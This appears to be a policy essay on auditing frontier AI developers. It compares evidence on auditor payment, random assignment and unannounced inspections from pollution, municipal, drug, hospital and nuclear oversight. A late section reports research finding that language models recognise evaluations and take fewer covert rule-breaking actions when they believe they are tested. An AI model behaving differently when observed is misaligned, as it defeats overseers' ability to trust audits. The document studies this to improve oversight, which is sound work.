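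The PCAOB has cooperative arrangements with foreign regulators, including those in Australia and Romania, and signed one with Cyprus in December 2025. No comparable agreement is known for auditors of AI. The government institutes that test models cooperate on methods, but they don't inspect private auditors for one another. An agreement to do so would have to specify which regulator leads an inspection, what confidential material may cross the border, and what happens if a government refuses to cooperate.

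In financial audit, the response to refusal was to delist the client. A government that requires AI audits could similarly decline to count an audit by a firm whose papers its overseer can't read. The developer would then have to hire another auditor, which is a much smaller burden than losing a stock market listing. The rule would therefore put less pressure on the auditor's government than the 2020 act put on China, but it could still keep unchecked firms out of the market.

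Such a rule would also be easy to abuse. A government that disliked a foreign auditor's findings could call the firm's work inadequate and withdraw recognition, without denying visas or imposing sanctions. Joint inspections with the auditor's home regulator would make this harder, because a second set of officials would have read the same papers. Limiting the grounds for punishment, as the PCAOB's inspections suggest, would also help. An auditor could then lose its recognition for lacking the evidence behind an opinion, but not for the opinion itself.

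## Does it matter more who chooses and pays the auditor?

A company that chooses and pays its auditor can reward a careless report with another contract, even if an overseer can punish the auditor for it. Prosecutors say Vale replaced the firm that refused to certify its dam at Brumadinho. If someone else had chosen and paid the auditor, the firm would have had much less to lose by refusing. The evidence on changing who chooses and pays the auditor is better than the evidence on foreign auditors, because it includes a randomised experiment that compared auditors' reports with a second measurement.

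### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor, who is supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution in its waste water and chimney gases, and report to the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors needed a certificate, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose the certificate for filing a false report. But plants paid an average of only 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit that would have cost around 40,000 rupees to do properly at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were presumably making up some of the readings.

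Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They randomly put about half of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

1. A lottery assigned each plant an auditor, which the plant had to use.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool of money, whatever it reported.
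3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of such a back-check, but nobody announced the visits.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

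The other plants continued to choose and pay their auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took unannounced readings at a sample of these plants, so the researchers could compare reported pollution with actual pollution in both groups.

The old system, in which plants chose their auditors, produced very poor information. For particles in chimney smoke, these auditors put 7 per cent of readings above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59 per cent above it. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which let a plant pass without looking suspiciously clean. The new rules removed most of the false reporting. The table gives some gaps in standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings vary, so that pollutants measured in different units can be compared.

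| | Plants that chose and paid their auditor | Plants under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Average reported pollution minus actual pollution | −0.30 standard deviations | −0.09 standard deviations |
| Share of readings that auditors put within the limit, minus the share the colleges did | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Share of particle readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit | Auditors 73%, colleges 19% | Auditors 39%, colleges 14% |

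These averages also allow a rough estimate of the share of violations that the auditors disclosed. Under the old system, the colleges found that about 44 per cent of all readings were above the limit, while the auditors reported about 16 per cent. If every violation the auditors reported was real, they disclosed about 35 per cent of the total. Under the new rules, the same calculation gives about 86 per cent. That is a larger improvement than the hypothetical rise from 0.5 to 0.8 in the earlier example of a domestic auditor, although the experiment changed more than who chose and paid the auditors.

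Audit firms that worked in both groups at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants under the new rules than at plants that paid them directly. The improvement therefore didn't come only from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at those under the new rules. Nearly all of the difference was in water pollution. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and limiting the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

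The dirtiest plants cut pollution the most, probably because they faced the most severe penalties if auditors reported accurately. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 per cent of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where readings were just above the limit. A truthful report on an AI developer would likewise change little if nobody with power over the developer acted on it. The new rules also didn't reduce the share of plants that avoided audits altogether, as about three in ten plants under the rules submitted no report in each of the two years, much the same as before.

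### What the experiment can't separate

Because Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, the experiment can't show whether assignment, the central pool, the back-checks or the bonus for accuracy mattered most. The fee was also nearly twice the usual price, so auditors could afford to take real measurements and had more to lose if they were removed from the scheme.

Reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. Auditors in the comparison group also seem to have reported more accurately after one of their clients had received a back-check. These are only clues, because neither comparison was randomised and other changes might explain the results.

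The researchers argue that each part of the scheme depends on the others. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even when paid from a central pool. Without back-checks, an assigned auditor could take the higher fee and still accept a bribe. An assigned auditor paid the old fee could not cover the cost of the work. This is economic reasoning and not a finding, but it gives reason to doubt that an AI scheme that copied only the central pool would achieve the Gujarat results.

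### Auditors drawn by lot in Italy

An Italian reform came closer to changing only who chooses the auditor. Accountants must check the budgets of Italian towns, and until 2012 the mayor's majority on the council chose them for a three-year term, renewable once. Since then, local offices of the Interior Ministry have drawn names by lot from a public list. The town still sets the fee, but national rules gave it very little discretion both before and after the reform.

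Each town switched to the lottery when its current auditor's term ended, which for historical reasons happened at different times between 2012 and 2015. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) compared towns that had switched with towns still waiting to do so. Far fewer auditors had local ties under the lottery. The share who lived in the town they audited fell from 31 per cent to below 1 per cent, and the share who had the same surname as a local politician fell from 7 per cent to about 1 per cent.

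Towns whose auditors were drawn by lot improved their budget balance by €16 per resident, or 8 per cent, and increased debt repayments by 9 per cent. Most of the money came from property tax revenue, which rose by more than 20 per cent because towns taxed more property, without raising rates. Mayors had perhaps tolerated evasion by people whose votes they wanted.

But Barone, Conti and colleagues (2020), in *Auditors' Conflict of Interest*, found that reported surpluses fell after the same reform. They think the new auditors forced towns to stop hiding bad results. To support this, they tested towns' accounts against Benford's law, which predicts how often each digit comes first in many sets of genuine numbers (about 30 per cent start with a 1). After the reform, accounts fitted the law better in central and southern Italy, but not in the country as a whole.

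The two studies may disagree partly because they define the budget balance differently. Vannutelli leaves out interest payments and grants from higher levels of government, while Barone and colleagues count all revenue and spending. Barone and colleagues also compare against towns in regions exempt from the reform, which Vannutelli excludes because those regions set their own budget rules. Vannutelli's comparison seems more careful, and debt repayments are hard to invent because the lender also keeps records. But nobody rechecked the accounts, so neither study can fully separate better finances from more honest bookkeeping. Both find that the accounts changed when mayors could no longer choose the auditor.

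The lottery changed more than who chose the auditor. It almost ended reappointment, which 57 per cent of auditors had previously received, and so removed a reason to please the mayor. It also opened the list to newcomers, who made up about 60 per cent of the pool.

Vannutelli found that the benefits came mostly from towns whose new auditor lived at least an hour away. This differs from the American evidence that nearby auditors do better, perhaps because Italian mayors and local accountants had unusually close ties. An hour's drive within Italy was enough, so the auditor didn't need to be foreign. However, about a fifth of the auditors drawn first declined the job, and those who lived far away were the most likely to do so. Vannutelli also found that the effects grew with auditors' expertise, so a lottery would lose some of its benefit if it assigned outsiders who don't understand the work.

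The reform made enemies. In 2019 the larger towns won back the right to choose the head of their three-person audit boards.

### Bond ratings and factory inspections

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. The company or government that issues a bond usually pays for its rating, and it can ask several agencies and use the most favourable rating. This practice, known as rating shopping, produces misleading ratings even if every agency is honest. If three agencies each have an independent 50 per cent chance of rating a bond too highly, the issuer has an 87.5 per cent chance (1 − 0.5³) of getting at least one inflated rating that it can publish. A developer that commissioned three evaluations and promoted the most favourable would mislead the public in the same way.

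Payment also seems to affect the judgement of credit rating agencies. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Standard & Poor's ratings with Moody's before and after 1974, when Standard & Poor's began charging issuers instead of investors. Moody's already charged issuers. Before the change, Standard & Poor's rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did, and afterwards the difference disappeared. Standard & Poor's ratings rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, such as those likely to bring in higher fees.

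Duflo and colleagues cite two more recent studies that support the same conclusion. Strobl and Xia compared a rating agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found a wider gap between their ratings of the same company where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied two teams at a single agency that rated complex bundles of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more commercially minded team that issued them, and the difference between the two predicted later downgrades. Both teams worked for the same company, so the monitoring team was more independent only in being further from the sale.

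In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at supplier factories. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid than when the buyer did. Audit teams also reported fewer if a member had visited the factory before, if the team had less training or experience, or if all its members were men.

The study counted reported violations without back-checks, so a longer list may partly reflect fussier auditors. Buyers may also pay for audits mainly where they already expect trouble. Despite these limits, the results suggest several cheap improvements to AI audits, such as better training, mixed teams and periodic changes of auditor. However, a new team may need months to understand an AI developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues make a similar point about company accounts and suggest assigning auditors for longer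 than a year in such cases.

### Should public bodies do the auditing?

Instead of changing how private auditors are paid, a government could audit developers itself. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines who does the auditing in nine high-risk areas, mostly in the United States, including aircraft, medical software and the computer security of nuclear plants.

Public bodies were more involved where information was sensitive, a company's claims were expensive to check, the risks were uncertain, or failure could badly hurt outsiders. They were also more involved in industries with few companies. In aviation, public officials help design the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. In radio device security, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies judge only the auditors.

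Frontier AI has all the features associated with public involvement in auditing. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies participate directly in safety-critical tests of models, especially tests that require access to a model's internals. Private firms under public supervision could handle governance and security audits, as well as tests that don't require such access. Public bodies might need hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU.

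The case studies support this advice only weakly. They describe how governments divide the work, but Stein and colleagues say they did not measure whether the audits were effective and assumed that a system works well if its auditors suit the conditions of the industry. Aviation gives good reason to doubt this. The US regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of these aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

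A public auditor doesn't need the developer's fee, but a minister can put pressure on it more easily than on a private firm. The stronger argument for a public auditor is that it can have a legal right to see a model's internals, whereas a private evaluator has to negotiate for access.

### New ways to pay AI auditors

Philanthropy and payments from developers currently fund AI evaluators. In an appendix, Brundage and colleagues list four alternative sources of funding: insurers, a fund run by a regulator, businesses that use AI in risky or regulated work, and a levy on the whole industry. They don't recommend any of these yet, but they want progress towards one by the end of 2026.

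Under pooled funding, every developer would pay into a common fund that pays the auditors. The amounts needn't be large. Suppose ten developers had a combined revenue of $100 billion and each needed a $5 million audit. A levy of 0.05 per cent of revenue would cover all ten audits. Stein and colleagues also favour a mixture of public money and industry fees, and Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank in Washington, wants companies and governments to contribute together. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed pooling, and names no other developer that has.

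Anthropic's support for a fund is welcome, but agreeing to pay into one doesn't oblige a developer to admit whichever auditor the fund sends. If the developer still chooses the auditor, the auditor has a reason to please it. METR takes no fee from OpenAI, yet when it drafted its report on the Hugging Face attack, it considered how the report might affect future invitations. For AI, the choice of auditor and control of access probably matter more than the fee.

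A public body, such as a regulator or an independent board, could assign an auditor to each developer, by lottery or according to expertise. The EU already has a version of this, since the Commission can appoint experts to examine a model. Under the American FRONTIER Act, the government would only license auditing organisations, and each developer would choose one of them.

Philanthropic grants have let evaluators work without charging fees, and have probably done more than any other source of funding to make independent evaluation possible. But a donor may hold shares in a developer or have firm views about AI risk, and may lose interest. Even with grant funding, the developer still decides whether to give evaluators access.

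An insurer that covers a developer against accidents wants to know the real risk, because it pays if the auditor is wrong. Brundage and colleagues consider insurers natural employers of auditors for this reason. The incentive is weaker for the worst disasters, because a policy has a maximum payout and the insurer loses no more if the damage is a hundred times that limit. An insurer also has no particular reason to publish what it learns.

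Companies that rely on a model would benefit from an honest audit, but each would rather let another pay. Bond investors had the same problem with credit ratings. One common explanation for why rating agencies switched to charging issuers is that photocopiers had made it easy to share ratings without paying.

A cap on the share of revenue an auditor earns from one client limits how much income any single developer can threaten to withdraw. But auditors that specialize in frontier AI have too few potential clients to stay below the usual caps. Paying them from a pooled fund solves this problem but makes them dependent on the fund, which becomes their main customer. The fund's managers should therefore have to give reasons for dropping an auditor, and developers should not control the fund's board.

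Back-checks would be harder for AI audits than for audits of chimney smoke. A second team can repeat a test of whether a model helps with a cyberattack if the developer keeps the same version and the team runs the test enough times to account for random variation. But it can't easily repeat an interview with a nervous employee, or a judgement about whether managers took a warning seriously. For these parts, an overseer could read the auditor's working papers or have two auditors reach their conclusions separately.

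### Are there enough auditors to draw from?

One objection to assigning auditors is that very few organisations can do the work. Gujarat's experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year, and the Italian list attracted about 22,000 accountants. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised AI safety evaluators probably employed only a few hundred people in total, including 21 to 50 at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo.

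With so few qualified auditors, a lottery would offer limited protection. Suppose that four organisations were qualified and one of them was lenient. A developer that wanted an easy audit would choose the lenient one every time, and a lottery would still assign it that auditor a quarter of the time. Compulsory random assignment could also make some audits worse, because a developer that would have chosen the best of the four would get it only a quarter of the time. Anthropic might have been such a developer when it invited METR.

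Matching auditors by expertise would avoid sending a biology specialist to examine a training run, although it would give the matching body more discretion. That body could also assign people instead of organisations, with a lead auditor from one organisation and specialists from others. Brundage and colleagues already expect auditors to combine in this way because no single organisation has all the necessary skills.

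Developers can also reasonably worry about their secrets, because an assigned auditor might have just left a competitor. The Italian system offers a possible compromise. The ministry draws three names for each post, and if the first auditor refuses or has a conflict of interest, the town must take the next in order. A developer could similarly be allowed to object to an auditor on listed grounds, but not to choose the replacement.

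More auditors might appear if the work no longer depended on invitations. In Italy, almost 14,000 newcomers joined the list of auditors once mayors stopped choosing them, and they had about as much general accounting experience as the old auditors. AI auditing lacks skilled people as well as invitations, so the supply would grow more slowly than it did in Italy. Higher fees would help, as would multi-year contracts that let an auditor train people.

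### Changes that one country can make

No study has directly compared foreign auditors paid by the company with domestic auditors assigned and paid by someone else. But the gains in Gujarat came entirely from local auditors, and Italy sent its towns other Italian accountants. A US law could similarly assign American auditors to American developers and pay them from a levy. This would require no treaty, export licence or visas.

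The developer's own government would still write the rules, and it might prefer lenient auditors for companies it regards as national assets. Choosing auditors by public lottery would make such favouritism harder than letting an official choose privately, as long as the official didn't also control which firms were eligible. Foreign firms could be eligible too, where export rules let them see the evidence, and the developer would have no more say over them than over local ones.

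## Do unannounced audits find more than announced ones?

Even an auditor that a regulator picks by lottery can report only the problems it finds, and a company that knows when the auditor is coming has time to prepare. An unannounced audit removes that time. The best evidence on whether unannounced audits find more comes from drug factories and hospitals, and it is mixed.

Advance notice helps a company hide something only if the notice period is longer than the hiding takes. A factory can move a suspicious drum in an hour and backdate training records in a few days, but it may need years to replace a contaminated building. Notice also gives managers time to find the right papers and make sure the people who understand them are at work. An auditor who arrives unannounced may find the chief engineer on holiday and the production line switched off.

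An unannounced visit therefore tends to give an auditor more access to evidence but may make the auditor less likely to recognise a problem in it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an auditor on an announced visit has a 0.5 chance of obtaining the evidence, a 0.7 chance of recognising the problem and a 0.8 chance of reporting it. The auditor would disclose 28 per cent of serious problems. If surprise raised the first chance to 0.7 but staff absences lowered the second to 0.6, the share would rise to about 34 per cent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8). If the second chance fell to 0.5 instead, the share would return to 28 per cent.

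### Drug factories in India and China

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects factories that make medicines for Americans, and more than half of them are abroad. In December 2019, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that FDA inspectors almost always arrived unannounced at American plants but gave foreign ones up to 12 weeks' notice. GAO warned that the notice might let manufacturers fix problems before inspectors saw them. The FDA gave notice partly because transport was unreliable in remote areas and inspectors needed an escort in some economic zones, according to FDAnews' *FDA Begins Unannounced Inspections in India* (2022).

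The FDA had already tried surprise inspections once, in India, where from January 2014 it gave plants one business day's notice or less. In an excerpt from her book *Bottle of Lies*, the journalist Eban (2019) describes the first visit, to a plant owned by the drug maker Ranbaxy. The FDA had planned it for a Monday but feared a leak, so two inspectors came on Sunday morning. They found dozens of workers backdating forms, and a notebook that listed the documents still to be forged. At another company, inspectors found perfect records of sterility tests on samples that did not exist.

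Eban reports that the share of inspections with the FDA's most serious result, meaning that the plant's failings warrant regulatory action, rose by almost 60 per cent, which would be a rise from 10 in every 100 inspections to nearly 16. She doesn't give the underlying counts, and the FDA is not known to have published an evaluation that confirms the figure. Other things also changed besides notice. The FDA stopped letting companies arrange its inspectors' travel, which had included golf outings and hotels whose staff passed on the inspectors' itineraries. It was also paying closer attention to India after Ranbaxy pleaded guilty in 2013 to falsifying data. The Ranbaxy visit is better evidence than the percentage, because the workers who were forging records on Sunday might well have finished by Monday.

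The FDA ended the experiment in the summer of 2015. Eban says it gave no explanation, and she suspects political pressure to approve more cheap medicines. According to GAO, the FDA later said that the experiment had lacked a proper protocol and criteria for judging it, and that the agency needed time to analyse the data. So after more than a year and a half of unannounced inspections, the FDA could not say how much difference the lack of notice had made.

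A second pilot, which began in India in March 2022 and later extended to China, has a better design. The FDA plans about 250 unannounced inspections and about 250 announced ones, according to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024). By May 2024 it had begun 110 unannounced inspections but only 32 announced ones, so it had little basis for comparison. The unannounced inspections also cost more, because the FDA sent two inspectors for safety where it had usually sent one. One plant had closed and staff at another said it was not ready, but the inspectors went to a different plant the next day.

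The pilot counts visits with up to 72 hours' notice as unannounced, although some plants get less than an hour. Speaking about Indian plants, an FDA inspector told Eban, "You give them a weekend, they'll put up a building." If many of the visits come with three days' warning, the pilot may understate what inspectors would find on truly unannounced visits.

The FDA was still assessing interim results in January 2025, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA's inspections of foreign drug manufacturers remain challenged*. On 6 May 2025 it nevertheless announced that it would expand unannounced inspections abroad. Cooley's *FDA Expands Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025) noted that the change could affect every foreign plant under the FDA's authority, but the agency had not yet explained how it would work. The FDA also planned to clarify its rules on inspectors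 refusing travel and lodging from the companies they inspect, according to Daily Intake's *FDA Announces Expanded Use of Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025).

The share of inspections at Indian plants with the most serious result fell from 12 per cent in 2015 to 8 per cent in 2025, even though visits had become more frequent and less predictable, according to *India's drugmakers show fewer side effects under harsher USFDA scrutiny* (2026), Vision IAS's summary of a press report. Plants may have improved because they could no longer rely on a warning. But the first experiment ran for much of 2015, which could have made that year's figure unusually high. The FDA has since expanded unannounced inspections, which probably work, though it has not yet shown how well, as there is no known published comparison of announced and unannounced visits in the second pilot.

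### A randomised trial in Danish hospitals

The one large randomised trial, *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017), found no clear benefit from unannounced inspections. It covered 23 of Denmark's 30 public hospitals. Each hospital was given the date of a meeting with the inspectors, so it expected an inspection in the two days before. The inspectors came then to 11 hospitals, chosen at random, and about three months early to the other 12.

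Teams of one doctor and one nurse rated the hospitals on 113 indicators, covering areas such as patient identification and medication use. Hospitals fell short on 4.0 per cent of ratings in surprise visits and 3.5 per cent in announced ones. The estimated difference of 0.6 percentage points could easily be due to chance, because the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.3 points fewer failures in surprise visits to 2.5 points more.

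That interval excludes the five-point difference the researchers had expected, but because failures were so rare, it doesn't rule out a large relative effect. An extra 2.5 points on top of 3.5 would mean about 70 per cent more failures, a bigger relative rise than the one Eban reports for India. The trial shows that surprise revealed few extra problems in good hospitals, but not whether it would reveal many more in bad ones.

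The hospitals also had little reason to prepare. Ehlers and colleagues had agreed not to publish individual results or let them affect accreditation. Danish doctors were already complaining about the time they spent preparing for inspections, so managers who expected a visit may not have prepared for it. If neither group prepared, the trial compared one set of unprepared hospitals with another. An Indian drug maker, by contrast, could lose access to the American market. An earlier Australian pilot, which Ehlers and colleagues cite, suggested that more organisations would fail to gain accreditation if inspectors came at short notice.

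The benefit of surprise probably also depends on the kind of problem. Indian companies were forging records, which takes preparation that a sudden visit can interrupt. A hospital ward that follows its medicine rules only loosely may do so even when it expects an inspection, so an inspector can see the problem on either kind of visit.

### What people do once the inspectors arrive

Once inspectors arrive for an unannounced visit, staff know that an inspection is under way. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) examined deaths among older patients at 1,984 American hospitals from 2008 to 2012. It compared patients admitted during an inspection week with those admitted in the three weeks before or after.

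Of patients admitted in inspection weeks, 7.03 per cent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 per cent in other weeks. Adjusting for differences between patients narrowed the gap to 0.12 percentage points, or about 290 fewer deaths among the roughly 245,000 patients admitted in inspection weeks. At major teaching hospitals, the adjusted gap was 0.38 points. Barnett compared the effect to drivers slowing down when they see a police car, according to Harvard Chan School's *Patients' chance of dying decreases during hospital inspections*.

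The study suggests that people behave better while someone is watching, though the reason for the drop is uncertain because infections and other measures of safety did not change significantly. It does not show that surprise is better than notice, since all the inspections were unannounced. Surprise can keep a company from spending weeks preparing, but an auditor who watches staff at work may still see better conduct than usual. Records from the weeks before the visit are less affected, provided nobody has altered them.

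### The PIP implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) passed years of announced inspections while filling breast implants with unapproved industrial silicone. About 300,000 women worldwide received its implants. TÜV Rheinland, the German certifier that PIP chose and paid, visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit, according to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that his staff hid the evidence before the certifier came. French regulators discovered the fraud at the factory in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures.

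Announced visits were only part of the failure. TÜV Rheinland never looked at PIP's business records or had the implants tested. A patient who sued TÜV Rheinland argued that invoices and delivery notes would have shown that PIP was not using the approved gel. An auditor could have asked for those on an announced visit. Unannounced visits are most useful when the auditor also checks the right things. It made no visible difference that the auditors were German and PIP was French, since the auditors could still have visited unannounced.

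European law at the time allowed certifiers to make surprise visits but did not generally require them. In September 2013 the European Commission recommended at least one every three years, lasting at least a day and conducted by two auditors. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which began to apply in 2021, requires a surprise visit at least once every five years. Certifiers must keep the schedule of these visits secret from the manufacturer and test a sample of its devices.

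PIP's fraud lasted roughly nine years, so even a visit every five years would have caught it in progress. But a one-year fraud has only a 20 per cent chance of coinciding with a single visit made at random within a five-year period. An AI developer can finish training a model in months, so auditors would need to be able to make surprise checks far more often.

### What surprise could mean at an AI developer

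AI developers probably have more reason to prepare for audits than Danish hospitals did. OpenAI and Anthropic may soon sell shares to the public, and an unfavorable audit could delay a product or alarm investors. Much of their evidence is also digital, and someone could alter it in minutes, so even a day's notice might be too long. Brundage and colleagues reserve regular unannounced inspections for their highest level of assurance, but an ordinary audit contract could allow more limited unannounced checks much sooner.

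The auditor could pick dates at random and ask for all the developer's monitoring logs from those days. Suppose that monitoring of internal agents fails on 5 per cent of days. The chance that a sample of *n* days includes at least one failure is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 64 per cent for 20 days and 90 per cent for 45. If the developer knew the dates in advance, it could check those logs before the auditor did and repair or explain away whatever it found.

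The developer could make later changes to its logs detectable by sending the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's log as soon as the day ends. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file that changes if even one character of the file changes. The auditor would learn nothing about the log's contents until it asked for the log itself. The method can't reveal events that nobody logged, so the auditor would also need to compare the logs with another record, such as one of computing hardware use.

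An auditor could ask at short notice for a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model from a particular point in training, and start testing it the same day. With several weeks' notice, a developer could train an awkward behaviour out of the model and hand over the improved version. Fingerprints would expose a substitution here too, and would make the length of notice less important. But developers don't keep every checkpoint, so the contract would have to specify which ones they must save.

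An auditor could hold unscheduled interviews by drawing names from the staff list and speaking to those people the same day, before a manager or lawyer had briefed them. Apollo can't do this freely at OpenAI because the company approves its confidential contacts. Random selection would also protect interviewees, since managers would find it harder to guess which of 30 engineers had mentioned a problem. People questioned without warning may misremember, so they should be able to correct their answers afterwards, and the auditor should keep both versions.

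Embedded evaluators offer another way to observe ordinary practice. A company can stage a two-day visit, but it would struggle to stage six months of daily work in front of evaluators who sit in its office and use its internal tools. After months there, evaluators can also tell an unusual log from a normal one. But staff soon learn what the evaluators are looking at, and the evaluators may become friendlier with them over time. If people behave better when observed, the evaluators' presence may make the company safer, but their observations would then overstate how safe it was before they arrived.

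The two methods work better together. An embedded team could use its knowledge of the company to decide where to look, then pick the specific logs, checkpoints and interviewees at random. Fixed end dates like those in OpenAI's pilots would also do less harm if the auditor could return unannounced after the pilot ended.

### Surprising the company and surprising the model

Unlike a drug inspection, an AI audit examines a model that may itself behave differently when tested. Even if the audit is unannounced, the model could detect from the auditor's first question that it is being tested.

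In 2025, models were already fairly good at recognising tests. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), gave models 1,000 prompts and conversations, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them which were tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

Models also seem to behave differently when they recognise a test. In September 2025 Apollo and OpenAI published experiments on models' covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information from a user. A model took fewer covert actions when the researchers edited its written reasoning to treat the situation as a test, and more when they removed such thoughts. Because the researchers changed the reasoning directly, this is stronger evidence than a correlation, although the situations were artificial.

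By February 2026, models' suspicion that they were being tested was interfering with outside assessments. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's capabilities and safety, says that Apollo saw no flagrant misbehaviour in preliminary tests. But the model often mentioned that it might be in a test, so Apollo thought it would need many further experiments to learn much about the model's alignment.

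Requesting a checkpoint at short notice helps the auditor get a genuine copy of the model, but that copy may still behave well because it recognises a test. Records of the model's real work inside the company avoid this problem. The model did that work before the auditor chose which records to read, so its behaviour was not a response to the audit, even if the company later had weeks of warning. A random sample of those records, with fingerprints to prevent tampering, would guard against both interference by the company and test recognition by the model. However, such records show only situations that have already come up, so an auditor still needs tests for rare and dangerous ones. Those tests should resemble the model's normal tasks as closely as possible.

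### Can a foreign auditor arrive unannounced?

A foreign auditor needs permission to enter a country before it can make an unannounced visit there. The FDA's pilot in China fell behind partly because of a new visa process and new laws on espionage and national security. In June 2024, seven of the nine drug inspector positions in the FDA's China office were vacant, so the agency had few people already in the country who could visit a plant at short notice.

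Auditors whose staff need visas can still make unannounced visits. For manufacturers in countries where the certifier's staff need a visa, the European Commission's 2013 recommendation on medical devices advised including an invitation in the contract, with the visit date left blank for the certifier to fill in. An AI developer could sign the same kind of invitation for a London auditor. A British citizen can often visit the United States on business without a visa, but still needs travel authorisation and may be refused entry at the border. The auditor should therefore obtain long-lasting travel permission for several people in advance.

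Security clearances take months, but the few foreign auditors who are eligible could also get them in advance. Export licences are a bigger obstacle to unannounced audits. The developer normally applies for the licence, so if the auditor needs a separate one for each piece of controlled technology, the developer and its government both learn what the auditor wants to see. A standing licence for a named team would avoid this, if the government were willing to issue one.

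Host governments may also want to attend inspections. Indian officials complained that the FDA was inspecting factories without Indian inspectors present, contrary to an understanding between the two countries, which the FDA denied (FDAnews' *India Not Getting Advance Notice of Inspections, Officials Charge*). A 2022 US Senate bill would have ended advance notice for routine foreign inspections except where the host country requires it (DCAT Value Chain Insights' *Evaluating FDA's Foreign Mfg Inspections*, 2022). Once local officials know about a visit, more people can leak it, and so can an agency's own local staff. During the first India experiment, the FDA booked inspectors' travel through the US embassy because people in its India office had been tipping off the industry.

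The developer controls its offices, staff passes and computer accounts, so it can keep an unannounced auditor waiting while it decides what to do. Drug makers have tried this with inspectors. Redica Systems' *Delay, Denial, or Limiting of Inspections Since 2008* counts 12 FDA warning letters up to 2016 to companies that delayed, refused or limited an inspection, seven of them in China and three in India. The FDA can respond by keeping the company's drugs out of the United States. A private auditor has no such power, so its contract would need to set a maximum wait, perhaps an hour, and let it publish any refusal.

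A foreign auditor could make surprise requests remotely, without entering the country or the developer's offices. An auditor in London, for example, could ask for a random day's logs and expect them within the hour. But export controls might prevent the developer from sending the most sensitive files abroad, and if the auditor had a team in San Francisco receive them, that team would be under the jurisdiction of the developer's home government. Nuclear inspectors can visit foreign sites at short notice because governments have agreed by treaty to admit them, but no government is known to have made a similar commitment to foreign AI auditors.

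## How do nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors from abroad get in?

Most governments have agreed by treaty to admit foreign weapons inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't divert uranium or plutonium to make them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Both send foreign inspectors into plants, some of them privately owned, that hold military or commercial secrets. But a government can reject individual inspectors, and a determined government can keep all of them out.

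### Who may come

The inspectors work for the two organisations, and the plants they visit neither hire nor pay them. Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, the agency's head sends the government each proposed inspector's name, nationality and qualifications, and the government has 30 days to answer. It can refuse without giving a reason and can withdraw its approval later. If repeated refusals hinder inspections, the agency's head can take the matter to the IAEA's 35-nation board. Many countries have also accepted the Additional Protocol, a later agreement that gives inspectors wider access. Under the protocol, an inspector counts as approved unless the government objects within three months.

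The Chemical Weapons Convention also allows refusals, but it limits their timing. A government has 30 days to reject names on the OPCW's list, and a later objection takes effect only after another 30 days. Once the government has received notice of an inspection, it can't remove an approved inspector from the team, which prevents it from waiting to see who is coming and then rejecting the specialist it fears most.

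The IAEA's standard agreement doesn't bar inspectors of any nationality, but a government can veto inspectors because of their nationality. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran was generally expected to accept inspectors from countries it had diplomatic relations with, a group that didn't include Americans.

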